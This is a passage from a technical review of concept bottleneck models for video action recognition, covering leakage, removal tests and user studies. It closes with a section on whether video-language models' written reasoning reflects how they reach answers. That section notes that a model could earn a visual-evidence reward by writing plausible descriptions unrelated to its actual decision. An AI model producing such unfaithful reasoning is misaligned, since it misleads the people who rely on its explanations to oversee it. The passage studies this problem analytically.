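where c contains the labels and the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing gives the strongest concepts the most influence, and dividing by the lengths means that only the relative sizes of the scores matter.

No person checks the labels, so "baseball bat" may score high in a clip that merely looks like baseball. The list also starts from the concepts GPT-4o generates for each action, so it would lack an unusual cue that the encoder picked up, such as a camera angle.

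The next table compares DANCE with other models on the same encoder, again VideoMAE. HAA-100 is another selection from the collection behind HAA-49.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 89.7 | 97.8 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| Words, with movement and context mixed | 87.4 | 96.3 | 66.5 | 85.5 |
| Words, with movement and context separate | 89.9 | 97.7 | 65.3 | 83.7 |
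| DANCE | 91.1 | 98.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 |

DANCE was slightly more accurate than the plain model on KTH and Penn Action and less accurate on the other two. The last two rows are the most informative to compare because those models use the same object and scene concepts but represent movement differently. Replacing words with poses raised accuracy by 5.4 points on HAA-100 and 3.8 on UCF-101. Separating the words by type lowered accuracy on both collections when done by itself.

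### Do people understand the concepts, and can they use them?

Lee and colleagues showed people a video with two explanations, one from DANCE and one from an alternative, and asked which better helped them understand why the model predicted the action. The alternatives were concepts written by GPT-4o, attributes experts had written for UCF-101, and regions highlighted by VTCD. In each comparison, more than 70% of responses favoured DANCE.

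In a second study, people rated how well a concept matched the movement in six clips that activated it strongly. Pose concepts scored 4.3 out of 5, expert attributes 3.4 and GPT-4o's phrases 2.3. These ratings measure how plausible the concepts seem to people, not how accurately they reflect the model's reasons for its predictions.

They also depend on the videos. Lee and colleagues ran a similar study to test the group's later model, TraCE, using clips of one person doing things like sitting down and clips of hands moving objects. In that study, DANCE's pose concepts scored 2.5, barely more than the 2.2 for phrases. A stick figure can show someone sitting down, but it doesn't show the object a hand is moving.

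The bottleneck also lets people correct a model without retraining it. DANCE labelled one cricket clip "table tennis shot", mainly because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and switching that concept off corrected the label.

A larger experiment used UCF-101-SCUBA, the test clips with replaced backgrounds. For "volleyball spiking", a fitting movement concept was active in the clips, but its weight for the class was zero. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one new one. With similar changes for golf and tennis swings, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.0%. (The volleyball change alone took accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%, so the two results apparently come from different selections of clips.)

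The zero weight suggests that the shortcut arose because objects and scenery were enough to identify volleyball on ordinary clips, and the penalty on weights favours dropping any concept that adds little. A concept bottleneck makes such shortcuts visible and easy to fix, but it doesn't prevent them, and favouring short explanations may even encourage them. The gain would probably be smaller on other clips if the researchers chose the three classes by looking at errors on the same altered clips.

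### MoTIF: following each concept through time

DANCE gives one score per concept for the whole clip. MoTIF, the model in *Concepts in Motion*, expresses its concepts in words and records when each one is present. Knab and colleagues divide the video into T windows. A vision-language model is given a few training videos per class and the class name, and proposes objects and actions as concepts. A frozen encoder trained on images or videos paired with text then compares every window with every concept phrase, which gives a table of scores with one row per window and one column per concept.

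An ordinary transformer would mix the columns in its first layer, and the names would lose their meaning. MoTIF instead applies attention to each column separately. For a concept with score xₜ in window t, the new value is

x′ₜ = Σᵤ aₜᵤ · θ_V xᵤ, with aₜᵤ = softmaxᵤ(θ_Q xₜ · θ_K xᵤ)

Here θ_Q, θ_K and θ_V are single numbers learned for this concept, whereas a normal transformer uses whole matrices. The value for "pouring" in one window can therefore depend on "pouring" in other windows, but not on "cup", although a later normalisation step links the concepts slightly. MoTIF adds a code for each window's position beforehand, so the order of the windows can matter.

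A linear classifier then computes a logit ℓₜ for each window, and MoTIF combines them as

ℓ = τ log Σₜ exp(ℓₜ/τ)

which gives the highest logits the most influence. If τ is 1 and three windows have logits of 5, 1 and 1, the result is 5.04, and the first window receives 96% of the weight. Concept contributions, weighted in the same way, show which concepts mattered and when.

For a clip of someone shooting a bow, the concepts that contributed most over the whole video were "bow" (5.2), "shoot" (1.7) and "bend" (1.6). Switching off "bow" changed the label to "run". On Breakfast, a collection of cooking videos, removing the four most influential concepts changed 97% of the labels, while removing four random ones changed 9%. Knab and colleagues also took 30 misclassified videos whose correct class was among the top five predictions and edited up to four concepts by hand. This corrected about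 80% of the errors, though the editors knew the right answers.

The table compares MoTIF with the same kind of concept scores averaged over the whole video, and with an opaque model. The MoTIF-ST variant allows limited mixing between concepts.

| Model | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF-101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged concept scores | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
| MoTIF | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
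| MoTIF-ST | 87.3 | 82.1 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| VideoMAE V2 (opaque) | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

Keeping track of time helps most on Breakfast, where the videos are long and have several stages. On SSv2, even MoTIF-ST remains 35 points behind the opaque model.

The bottleneck accounts for only part of that gap, because the two models have different encoders. In the comparison by Assran and colleagues, a frozen Perception Encoder with an opaque classifier reached 55.4% on SSv2. MoTIF-ST uses an encoder from the same family, so a rough estimate is that the bottleneck and its simpler classifier lower accuracy by about 14 points, and the encoder and its training account for the remaining 21. Adapting a smaller Perception Encoder to SSv2 raised MoTIF's accuracy from 37.3% to 44.8%, which also suggests that the encoder matters a great deal.

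Keeping the concepts separate reduced accuracy on SSv2 by up to 10.1 points compared with allowing full attention between them, but it meant that each contribution belonged to a single concept. In 400 comparisons judged by a language model, explanations from separate concepts won 67% of the time and those from mixed concepts 17%.

MoTIF can use order when the task requires it. On artificial sequences whose class depended only on order, it scored 87.0%, and shuffling reduced this to 21.1%, about the level of guessing. On SSv2, though, shuffling the windows lowered the accuracy of a version with fewer concepts only from 30.0% to about 27%. The attention step can only use changes that appear in the concept scores. If "hand" and "cup" score the same whether the cup moves left or right, following the scores through time doesn't recover the direction.

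*Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) seeks a compromise between isolating concepts and letting them mix freely. Its model learns a limited number of connections between named concepts, and users can inspect and change these connections. To forecast the next activity, the model predicts the concept scores of future video windows. A correction to one score carries over into later predictions. In the paper's tests, such corrections fixed some wrong forecasts without making correct ones wrong.

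### Mixing the concepts: Yoshiyama and colleagues

*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) gives up separate concepts to get a more flexible classifier. It uses a Perception Encoder to score overlapping six-second segments against thousands of phrases, then feeds the scores to an ordinary transformer. The baseline feeds the encoder's own vectors to a transformer instead.

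On YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos with 89 recipes, the best concept model reached 89.5%, compared with 90.7% for the baseline. On the household activities in ActivityNet, the figures were 93.5% and 94.3%. Concepts written as full sentences, such as "add some parmesan cheese and salt to pot", worked about as well as short entries such as "parmesan cheese" and "add salt".

The number of concepts kept per segment mattered much more. With all 8,973 short concepts, accuracy on YouCook2 was 73.7%. Keeping the five highest-scoring objects and the five highest-scoring actions in each segment, and setting the rest to zero, raised it to 87.2%. Keeping 20 of each gave 89.5%, and 40 gave 88.4%. On ActivityNet, the gain was about three points. Yoshiyama and colleagues suspect that thousands of irrelevant scores act as noise. The full list contains every score that the shorter one does, so missing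 information is an unlikely cause.

Even the shorter list is too long to read, because a five-minute video has about 100 segments with 40 concepts each, which gives the transformer about 4,000 scores. The transformer also mixes these scores, so multiplying a score by its weight no longer gives its contribution to the prediction. The researchers instead set one concept's scores to zero throughout the video and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls.

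For a video of miso soup, the most important concept was "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup", but removing it lowered the probability by only about 0.007. One suggested explanation is that several steps of the recipe each provide a little evidence. The second most important concept, "dissolve some miso in the boiling broth", is nearly the same, so removing only one of them may also understate its importance, as happens with redundant attention heads.

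The method can still help explain errors. When the model labelled a video of bulgogi as "galbi", another Korean beef dish, the five most influential concepts all described galbi or short ribs and counted against the correct class.

The order of the steps seems to play a modest role in classifying these videos. Averaging the scores over time and using a simpler classifier lowered accuracy on YouCook2 from 89.5% to 86.0%. Many recipes can be recognised from their ingredients, whatever order the steps come in.

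### Where accuracy holds and where it drops

The TraCE study reran the older designs with five random seeds each, on the same VideoMAE encoder. NTU Mutual covers five interactions between two people, such as hugging and pushing. Chiral SSv2 is the selection of clips in which the direction of movement determines the label.

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Words | DANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
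| KTH | 91.1 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| NTU Mutual | 99.7 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Chiral SSv2 | 86.6 | 77.6 | 81.7 |

On UCF-101, where static cues identify many of the classes, a bottleneck lowers accuracy by one or two points. On Chiral SSv2, it lowers accuracy by nine points with words and five with poses. The loss is therefore larger when the label depends on movement, especially movement that the vocabulary can't express. On NTU Mutual, the drop is smaller in points, but DANCE's error rate is nearly ten times the plain model's (2.9% against 0.3%).

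The apparent gains are less meaningful. DANCE's lead on KTH shrank from 1.4 points in the original study to 0.2 in the rerun. In the basic design, any gain must come from how training went, because both steps after the encoder are linear. Their product, W_A W_C, is a single matrix, so a plain linear classifier on the same encoder could compute exactly the same logits.

Several of the test sets are too small or too easy to measure precisely how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. Penn Action has 2,326 videos in total, so DANCE's lead of 0.3 points there is seven videos at most. The YouCook2 test set has 210 videos, so the 1.2 points between Yoshiyama and colleagues' two models is two or three videos. On ActivityNet, 0.8 points is about seven of 899 videos. Yoshiyama and colleagues averaged over several training runs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from small test sets.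 Their figures are also the best of 15 combinations of vocabulary and cut-off, which may make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

Other choices can affect accuracy more than the bottleneck does. The plain VideoMAE model scored 95.3% on Penn Action in the PCBEAR study and 97.8% in the DANCE study. That 2.5-point gap is larger than any difference DANCE's bottleneck made on Penn Action. On HAA-100, changing MoTIF's encoder raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 89.9%, so MoTIF's lead over DANCE there, 89.9% against 70.7%, is weak evidence about which concepts are better.

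The small loss of accuracy in the rerun also depends on what the encoder had already learned. The researchers used versions of VideoMAE trained on the action labels of each dataset, or of the larger collection it came from, so the encoders had learned much of how to separate the classes before any concepts were added. MoTIF's frozen encoders had no such training for SSv2, and its accuracy there was far lower.

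## Does a concept bottleneck expose the reasoning or only its last step?

In the baseball example, anyone can check the classifier's sum, in which the field contributed 1.8 to "baseball swing" and the bat contributed 1.0. But an encoder with millions of parameters computes the concept scores used in that sum, and how it does so is as opaque as how an ordinary action model produces its label. The "baseball bat" score might depend on the bat, the player's stance, or the field, which appears with bats in most training clips. If it depends on the field, the explanation lists the field twice, once mislabeled as the bat.

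The usual design does not prevent this. Every concept score is a weighted sum of the same numbers, which describe the whole clip, so the score for "baseball bat" can draw on any part of the clip. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) identifies this as a source of error in image models. In one example, masking the parts of a bird that certain concepts describe raised several of those concepts' scores, when it should have lowered them.

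Other studies of bird pictures support the same conclusion. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and that those for "leg colour" missed the leg, though they caution that heat maps may be a poor tool for this. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided heat maps and altered the image outside the region a concept refers to. Many models' concept scores changed, even on data that offered no shortcut to learn.

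*SUB* (2025) tests concept scores on synthetic birds that have one attribute swapped for another. Bottleneck models that had done well on ordinary bird pictures detected the new attribute at most 45.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94.0% for people. Some models may simply tend to answer "no", since one correctly identified the old attribute as absent 91.6% of the time but detected its replacement only 11.2% of the time. Still, the models seem to base their scores partly on the attributes that the bird's species usually has.

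### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information about the label that the concept itself doesn't contain. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose a model has to tell "golf swing" from "tennis serve" using only the score for "baseball bat", and no clip contains a bat. (The numbers are illustrative.) The true value of the concept is 0 in every clip, so knowing it is no help. But golf clubs look slightly like bats, and the encoder gives golf clips a score of 0.10 and tennis clips a score of 0.02. The classifier then only has to learn

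logit(golf) − logit(tennis) = 100 · (z − 0.06)

where z is the bat score. The difference is +4 for golf and −4 for tennis, so the model labels every clip correctly with a probability of 98%. Its explanation for each of these labels is about a bat that isn't there. If a user corrects the score to its true value of 0, the difference becomes −6, and the model calls every golf clip a tennis serve.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, Y the label and I the mutual information. There is task leakage if

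I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

With equal numbers of golf and tennis clips, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept in place of the label. For example, a bat score may respond to the field.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced real leakage in much the same way. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data with no fours or fives in it. A second network, given only those two scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. They argue that a score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also contains some information about where the input lies among the others.

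The order of training also affects how much extra information leaks through the concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade knee X-rays from one medical concept at a time. When they trained the concept layer and the predictor together, the average error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had higher errors, of 0.59 to 0.80, so the jointly trained models must have passed extra information through the score. When they trained the concept layer first, the errors were much closer to those of the predictor given true values. Most video bottlenecks also train the concept layer first, which reduces leakage, but the digit experiment did the same and its scores still leaked information.

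### Accuracy with meaningless concepts

With enough concepts, leakage can carry everything the encoder knows. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for concept layers with completely random weights. Suppose the encoder's vector has d numbers, there are k random concepts, and we want to imitate some linear classifier with weights w that reads the encoder directly. The expected squared error of the best imitation is at most

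λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the encoder's vectors in any direction. The second case is ordinary algebra. If the encoder's vector is (x₁, x₂) and two meaningless concepts have the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, half of their sum is x₁ and half of their difference is x₂. The classifier can recover the original vector and do whatever it would have done without a bottleneck.

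Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar test on a popular image bottleneck whose concept labels come from another model. Before training, he shuffled the concept labels among the images so that they were unrelated to the pictures. The bottleneck still classified 65.3% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, nearly as many as with the real concept labels and far more than the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have removed every shuffled concept. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out meaningless concepts, although the filter offers some protection against them.

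One remedy is to round every score to yes or no. Both bat scores in the golf example would round to 0, which would close the leak. In Park's test, models with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1.0% on shuffled labels. But rounding discards legitimate information about uncertain cases, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and it doesn't prevent all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images.

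Another approach restricts which concepts the classifier may use. Srivastava and colleagues limit the average number of concepts per class. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a tree, so that each branching decision has its own small set. With random concepts, the tree still reached 75% accuracy on a ten-class image task, below an ordinary bottleneck but well above chance.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) instead aims to base each score on the relevant part of the picture, but that may not be enough. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) computed each score from one small patch, so the source of the evidence was certain, and found that scores for other parts of the bird were based on the head. The concept labels in that test were the same for every bird of a species, so a patch that identifies the species is enough to predict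 all of them.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the cause more directly, with training that aims to make each score contain only information about its own concept. For video, though, the obstacle is usually the lack of true concept labels. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) points out that leakage is much harder to reduce without such labels. Even with them, leakage is difficult to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with almost no measured leakage predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

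Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to abolish leakage is misguided. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. He argues that some leakage is benign, provided that training also teaches the model to answer correctly when a user supplies all the concept values. This is a good argument if the purpose is to let a radiologist correct a model, but it is less convincing if the purpose is to find out why the model gave its answer, because the leaked information can decide the label without appearing in the explanation. He replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain a prediction even without leakage. That may be so, but without leakage the value given for each listed concept would at least represent only that concept.

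### TraCE: motion concepts from trajectories

TraCE, which Lee and colleagues published in November 2026, is a good test case because it comes with more checks than the earlier video bottlenecks. It keeps DANCE's separate object and scene concepts but replaces the pose concepts, which can't represent a moving cup or ball.

The method starts with optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in a frame moves before the next frame. If Fᵣ(p) is that movement for point p in frame r, then

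pᵣ₊₁ = pᵣ + Fᵣ(pᵣ)

follows the point through a short clip, normally 16 frames long. The result is a trajectory of 15 steps, or 30 numbers. Lee and colleagues keep only trajectories that start on something in the foreground, and of those only the 5% with the most movement. They then group similar trajectories. Each group is a motion concept without a name, and viewers see its most central trajectory drawn over the video. A trajectory records only the steps, so a hand and a cup that move left in the same way belong to the same concept.

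A video-language model produces the object and scene concepts by listing what is visible in the training videos, rather than deriving them from the action names. The concept set for Chiral SSv2, a direction-sensitive subset of Something-Something, contains 154 motion, 404 object and 286 scene concepts.

The concept layer then learns to predict what share of the clip's trajectories belongs to each motion concept, using VideoMAE's vector for the clip. The finished model doesn't calculate optical flow, so a high score for a leftward trajectory is a prediction that such movement is present. That prediction can depend on anything the encoder picks up that accompanied leftward movement in training.

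Across four action datasets, TraCE averaged 90.8%, compared with 91.8% for the same encoder without a bottleneck and 89.8% for DANCE. Its largest lead over DANCE was on Chiral SSv2, where it scored 84.9% and DANCE scored 81.7%.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the concepts that mattered most for a label corresponded to movement of the hands and objects in the clip. They took the ten motion concepts with the largest contributions, found their trajectories in the video, and calculated the percentage of annotated boxes that contained the start of at least one of these trajectories.

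| Concepts | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| DANCE, top ten poses | 42.3 | 7.6 |
| TraCE, top ten trajectories | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| TraCE, ten at random | 29.1 | 28.5 |

The improvement on objects is large, and the random row shows that it isn't just due to having trajectories everywhere. But the trajectories in this check come from the test video's optical flow, and the model never receives that flow. The figures show that the top concepts match movements that occur on hands and objects, but not that the encoder got the scores from those places.

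### Signs of leakage in TraCE

Some of TraCE's results suggest that its concepts leak, although Lee and colleagues don't discuss them in those terms. The classes in Chiral SSv2 come in pairs that differ in the direction of movement, such as pulling something from left to right or from right to left. Object and scene concepts should help a model recognise the pair but not choose between its members. If the members are equally common and involve the same objects and scenes, a model with only object and scene concepts should be right about half the time at best, but it was right 74.6% of the time.

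*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as a model's accuracy beyond that of the best possible predictor given the true concept values. By that definition, leakage here is about 25 points. The figure is rough because some objects may be moved more often in one direction, and a cup left on the floor is a visible clue that it moved down. These effects probably don't account for all 25 points. VideoMAE's vector contains a lot of information about direction, and scores with names like "cup" and "kitchen" can easily carry that information.

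The effect of the number of concepts supports the same conclusion. When Lee and colleagues tried different language models as sources of object and scene concepts, a list of 152 concepts gave 61.5% accuracy, one of 393 gave 71.8%, and three with over a thousand each gave 75 to 78%. (The language model they chose has 74.6% here too, so this comparison evidently left out the motion concepts.) Longer lists may contain more useful objects, but the theorem about random concepts predicts such a rise even if they don't. TraCE has more concepts than the 768 numbers in VideoMAE's vector, with 844 on Chiral SSv2 and 1,815 on UCF-101.

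The penalty on the classifier's weights offers some protection against leakage, since the theorem assumes that the classifier can use every concept freely. TraCE reached 83.8% on Chiral SSv2 with an average of 25 concepts per class, and 67.7% with five. A short list is easier to read and limits how much information can leak. But training picks the five from 844 concepts by how well they predict the label, and any leaked information counts toward that.

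Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlap between the object and scene groups directly. Of the 50 encoder numbers that mattered most for objects and the 50 that mattered most for scenes, 34 were the same, compared with about three expected by chance. They added a penalty for similar weights, which reduced the overlap to 21 and raised accuracy from 84.2% to 86.9%. Less overlap makes the groups more distinct, but it doesn't stop either group from carrying information about direction.

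### What happens when concepts are removed

The motion concepts have no names, but each trajectory has a direction that can be checked against the true movement. Lee and colleagues labelled every motion concept as left, right, up or down according to its central trajectory. In 572 test videos with a known direction, the concept with the highest activation matched that direction 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

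They then set some of the motion scores to zero and reran the classifier. For each video, they removed the same number of concepts in each condition: those with the true direction, those with the opposite direction, or random ones with any direction except the true one.

| Concepts removed | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers that became wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | – |
| True direction | 56.9 | 30.1 |
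| Opposite direction | 82.2 | 3.6 |
| Random, not the true direction | 82.1 | 3.7 |

This is stronger evidence than most removal tests provide. Researchers usually remove the concepts that contributed most to the prediction, as in the deletion test for heat maps. In a linear classifier, that is bound to lower the score, because the score is a sum of contributions. Here, the researchers chose which concepts to remove based on the direction of a trajectory, which they had fixed without looking at the classifier. The result shows that the classifier relies on the concepts a person would expect it to.

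The controls could be stricter. Removing concepts with the wrong direction might do little regardless of what they mean, because they are probably less active in the clip and the penalty sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. A fairer control would remove concepts with a different direction that had contributed just as much.

The same test on question answering is too small to add much, with only 28 videos, of which the model originally answered 13 correctly. Removing the true direction lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 23.9%, or about six fewer correct answers. Removing the opposite direction turned four of the 13 correct answers into wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because enough wrong answers became right.

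On STAR, a larger set of four-option questions, Lee and colleagues removed the 5% of motion concepts that most supported the chosen answer. Accuracy fell from 53.4% to 12.9%, but only to 52.1% when they removed random motion concepts instead. Removing all the motion concepts gave 24.7%, about the level of guessing. The targeted removal lowered accuracy further because it took away support for the chosen answer and left the support for the other options, so correct answers were especially likely to change.

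None of these tests can detect leakage. In the golf example, setting the bat score to zero in every clip would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. A removal test would count this as dependence on the concept "baseball bat". The classifier does use that score, but the model has never been given a clip of a bat. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) treats a fast drop in accuracy after removing the top concepts as a sign of little leakage, because a model with random concepts lost accuracy slowly. That measure would wrongly rate the golf model's leakage as very low.

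Correcting a single error also exposes only the last step. In one clip of someone pushing an object from right to left, TraCE answered "opening bottle", largely because of the object concept "bottle cap". Switching that concept off corrected the label. The concept's score therefore caused the mistake, but what in the clip caused that score remains unknown.

### Changing the video instead of the score

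One has to change the video to find out what a concept score depends on. Lee and colleagues did this by playing clips backwards and by rotating them 90 degrees. The predicted direction changed as it should in 79.2% of the reversed clips and 63.1% of the rotated ones. The rate was 94.0% for reversed clips of downward movement and 55.8% for those of upward movement. When the model labelled a reversed clip correctly, 80.1% of its five most active motion concepts had the new direction, compared with 32.8% when it was wrong.

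So the concepts and the label usually change together, as we would expect if the encoder detected movement, the concept layer scored it, and the classifier used the score. But the concepts would also reverse with the label if they were derived from it. VideoMAE's earlier training included the action labels, so it may have largely classified the clip as "pushing something from left to right" before the concept layer, which may then derive its score for rightward movement from that classification.

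Reversing a clip also swaps its first and last frames. If the encoder computed direction from the hand's starting position, a reversed clip would give the opposite answer even without a feature for motion. The same coupling problem therefore arises one layer further down, in the encoder.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the motion concepts don't just depend on familiar objects. When the test clips contained only kinds of object absent from the concept layer's training clips, a version of TraCE with only motion concepts scored 94.4%, and the model without a bottleneck scored 89.5%. However, those objects may have appeared in the encoder's earlier training on Something-Something. On 65 videos from a different source, the scores were 43.1% and 41.5%, a difference of one video.

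*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests a further check, which is to train two bottlenecks with the same concepts and swap their classifiers. Accuracy should stay about the same if "bat" means the same thing in both, but fall sharply if each classifier has adapted to information found only in its own model's scores. The test needs no true concept labels, which makes it practical for video, but it can't detect when both models have learned the same shortcut.

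### What people's preferences measure

Using the question from DANCE's user study, Lee and colleagues asked 50 people which of two explanations of a prediction was more helpful. At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over DANCE and over motion concepts described in words, and about 78% favoured it over a method that shows heat maps with concept labels.

The answers again measure plausibility, since the participants couldn't know how the model reached its label. They could only judge which explanation was clearer and fit the video better. If TraCE shows an arrow following a cup to the left and the label is "pulling something from right to left", the explanation makes sense whether the model used the cup's movement or the position of the hand in the first frame.

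Better controls make such a study more informative without changing what it measures. When people rated how well single concepts matched the movement in clips, TraCE's concepts scored 4.2 out of 5. Random TraCE concepts shown with the same clips scored 2.7, so people weren't simply rating anything with arrows highly. Replacing DANCE's pose concepts with random ones made almost no difference to their scores. These results are good evidence that trajectories communicate movement well. In a third study, on question answering, both models had given the same correct answer, so people couldn't favour an explanation because its model was right. They preferred TraCE to pose concepts in 85.6% of comparisons and to concepts in words in 70.4%.

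A study of this kind could include an explanation from a different network that predicted the same label for the same video. If participants liked it just as much as the first model's own explanation, their preference would not depend on how the first model reached its answer.

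## What can be learned when the model's internals are closed?

Most methods described so far need the model's files. Someone who sends a clip to a commercial video-language model doesn't have them, but often gets several sentences of reasoning along with the answer. For the baseball clip, the reply might describe a player who plants her feet and swings a bat, and conclude that she is batting. Such reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

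These models write a reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece can depend on the video, the question and everything written so far. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, express the probability of some reasoning c followed by an answer a as

p(c, a | q, v) = p(c | q, v) · p(a | c, q, v)

where q is the question and v is the video. The last factor contains c, q and v, so the answer can depend on the written steps, but it can also come directly from the video or from the wording of the question. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, describe the same bypass in models that answer questions about images. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models often give their final answer the highest probability before the first reasoning step or within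 the first few.

For some problems, though, the written steps probably do help produce the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each word, so it needs intermediate steps to carry out a search of unknown length. Recognising a baseball swing doesn't require such a search, since ViViT can label an action with twelve layers and no text. We therefore have less reason to assume that the written steps produced the answer in action recognition.

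### Reasoning that drifts away from the clip

Luo and colleagues tested several video-language models on ten sets of questions about videos, having them answer once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight of the ten sets, while GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, improved on most of them. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of the sets. VideoHallucer tests whether models invent content, and VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning. VER is the researchers' remedy.

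| Test set | Qwen: direct | Qwen: reasoning | Qwen after VER: reasoning | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 63.6 | 59.8 | 64.1 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Video-MME | 59.2 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| VideoHallucer | 51.8 | 44.1 | 53.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 32.3 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 27.8 | 45.3 |

Many of the wrong answers followed logically from a false description. In one clip, a hand bends a piece of paper. Qwen wrote that the paper appeared bent and the hand seemed about to straighten it, then chose "straightening something". Luo and colleagues call this visual thinking drift. They suggest that once a mistake is in the text, later steps build on it instead of going back to the video. If each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, a ten-step chain has only a 74% chance of being error-free.

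A false description can still be a faithful explanation of the model's answer. If Qwen chose "straightening" because it had just written that the hand was about to straighten the paper, the text shows where the mistake came from. Accuracy was lower with reasoning, which suggests that the text affected some answers, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

VER (Visual Evidence Reward) is a training method that gives the model extra reward when its answer is correct and its reasoning mentions the relevant visual evidence. A larger model lists that evidence in advance, and a language model checks whether the reasoning refers to it. After this training, accuracy with reasoning was 4.0 points higher on average across the ten sets and 9.0 points higher on VideoHallucer. But the average gain over the original Qwen answering directly is less than two points, which means much of the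 improvement is the recovery of accuracy that Qwen had lost by reasoning.

The reward also doesn't check whether the answer depends on the evidence. A model could earn the full bonus by reaching the answer some other way and then writing a good description of the clip. Uppaal and colleagues' measure of "visual faithfulness" has the same limit. It uses a separate model to check whether each descriptive step is true of the image, which doesn't show whether the text reflects how the model being tested decided.

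### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, showed that the reasoning written by two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL changes with the video and is not boilerplate. They kept each question but replaced its video with another from the same type of task. The new reasoning shared few words with the old (an overlap of 0.14 for the larger model and 0.12 for the smaller, where identical vocabulary would give 1), and the final answer changed in 67.2% and 59.9% of cases, respectively. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation can't explain these changes.

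Even so, asking for reasoning didn't make the models more accurate. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 51.8%, or to 53.3% when answers were read from the replies more leniently. The larger model's fell from 61.7% to 56.3%, or to 59.3% with the lenient reading, which is too close to 61.7% to count as a clear drop.

Swapping the video shows that both the model's written reasoning and its answer depend on the video, but not that the answer depends on the reasoning. A new clip would also change both if the model formed its answer directly from the clip and then described the clip separately. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning while keeping the original input the same.

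Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this for still images. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason and include the enlarged crop in their reasoning alongside the text. In one test, the researchers used GPT-4o to insert small mistakes into the text and kept the crops. In the other, they kept the text and replaced each crop with a different part of the picture. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. SCCM is the researchers' own training method.

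| Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Model trained with SCCM | −17.80 | −3.66 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual steps and rely on the text. The first two rows show that wrong text can change an answer, but the small effect of wrong crops is harder to interpret because the full picture was still available and the text stayed the same. If the model had zoomed in on a red scarf and written "the scarf is red", that sentence would remain after the crop was gone. The crop could therefore have been necessary for writing the text but not for answering once the text was written.

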